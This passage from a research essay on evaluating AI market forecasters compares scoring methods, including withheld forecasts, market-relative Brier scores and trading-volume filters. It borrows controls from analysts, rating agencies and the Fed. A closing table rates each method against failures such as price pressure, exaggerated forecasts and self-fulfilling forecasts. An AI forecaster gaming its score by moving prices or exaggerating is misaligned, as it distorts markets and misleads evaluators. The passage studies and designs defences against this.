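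Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's design comes closest to the methods above. Nobody can see a forecast until the deadline, so it cannot affect its benchmark market price. Each model's result is the market's Brier score minus the model's own. Like zero-sum scoring, this cancels the gain from making an event more predictable if the forecast's influence on the event is weak. But the forecasts become visible before the outcomes are known, so they can still influence events that people are able to change.

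Small advantages take many forecasts to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that confirming an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 forecasts, and an advantage of 0.01 about 1,400. On the same assumptions, an advantage of 0.006, the gain from exaggeration in the earlier example, would take about 3,900. The model results they report so far come from a simulation.

They also argue against scoring by trading profit, because it mixes accuracy with timing and the size of bets. Zhang and colleagues' results support this argument, since the same six models lost 22.6% on average on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, over different periods and with different choices of market. Scoring by profit also directly rewards a trader for pushing up the price of something it already owns. Valuing holdings at what they would sell for limits this, because buying up the cheapest offers doesn't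 necessarily raise what others will pay.

Several benchmarks already favor targets that are harder to move, though for other reasons. ForecastBench prioritizes questions with active trading. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) selects events by trading volume because busy markets may have more informative prices. *CruxBench* (2026) gives less weight to prices with little trading around them.

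### Controls on analysts, rating agencies and central banks

Some existing rules would carry over. Brokers may not trade on advance knowledge of their own research, and a company that runs an AI forecaster could follow the same rule, especially for withheld forecasts. It would also help if the company disclosed any holdings in the shares it covers and any payments from the companies that issued them.

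The European calendar for sovereign ratings stops agencies from choosing when to publish. A similar calendar would stop an AI forecaster from publishing when few people are trading and prices are easy to move. Releasing forecasts to everyone at once, as the Fed does with its decisions, works for published forecasts but not for a chatbot that answers each user privately. Forecasts could also be withheld during scheduled periods, like the Fed's blackout periods, when a system releases nothing about certain shares. Choosing the dates of these periods at random would make a better test than using fixed dates.

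The cliff effects of credit ratings are also a reason to keep AI forecasts out of regulations, fund mandates and loan contracts.

Manso's proposal to favour the borrower's survival would suit share forecasts poorly, since it would reward optimism. The Fed's power to make its own forecasts come true does not apply to them either. None of these controls changes what a forecaster earns for being right, so they would have to be combined with a better scoring method.

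The table shows whether each method removes, reduces or leaves the reward that a forecaster can get from each kind of failure.

| Method | Temporary price pressure | Exaggerated forecasts | Harmful self-fulfilling forecasts | Same advice from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only withheld forecasts | Removes | Removes | Removes | Leaves |
| Grade after a longer wait | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces |
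| Subtract estimated impact | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves | Reduces if the estimate includes their users' trades |
| Score conditional forecasts for accuracy | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves | Reduces if the conditions include their users' trades |
| Score an estimate of the divergence | Leaves | Removes | Leaves | Leaves |
| Score forecasters against each other | Reduces if influence is weak | Removes for conditional forecasts | Leaves unless forecasts are conditional | Leaves |
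| Forecast large, heavily traded shares | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Forecast outcomes that are already fixed | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |
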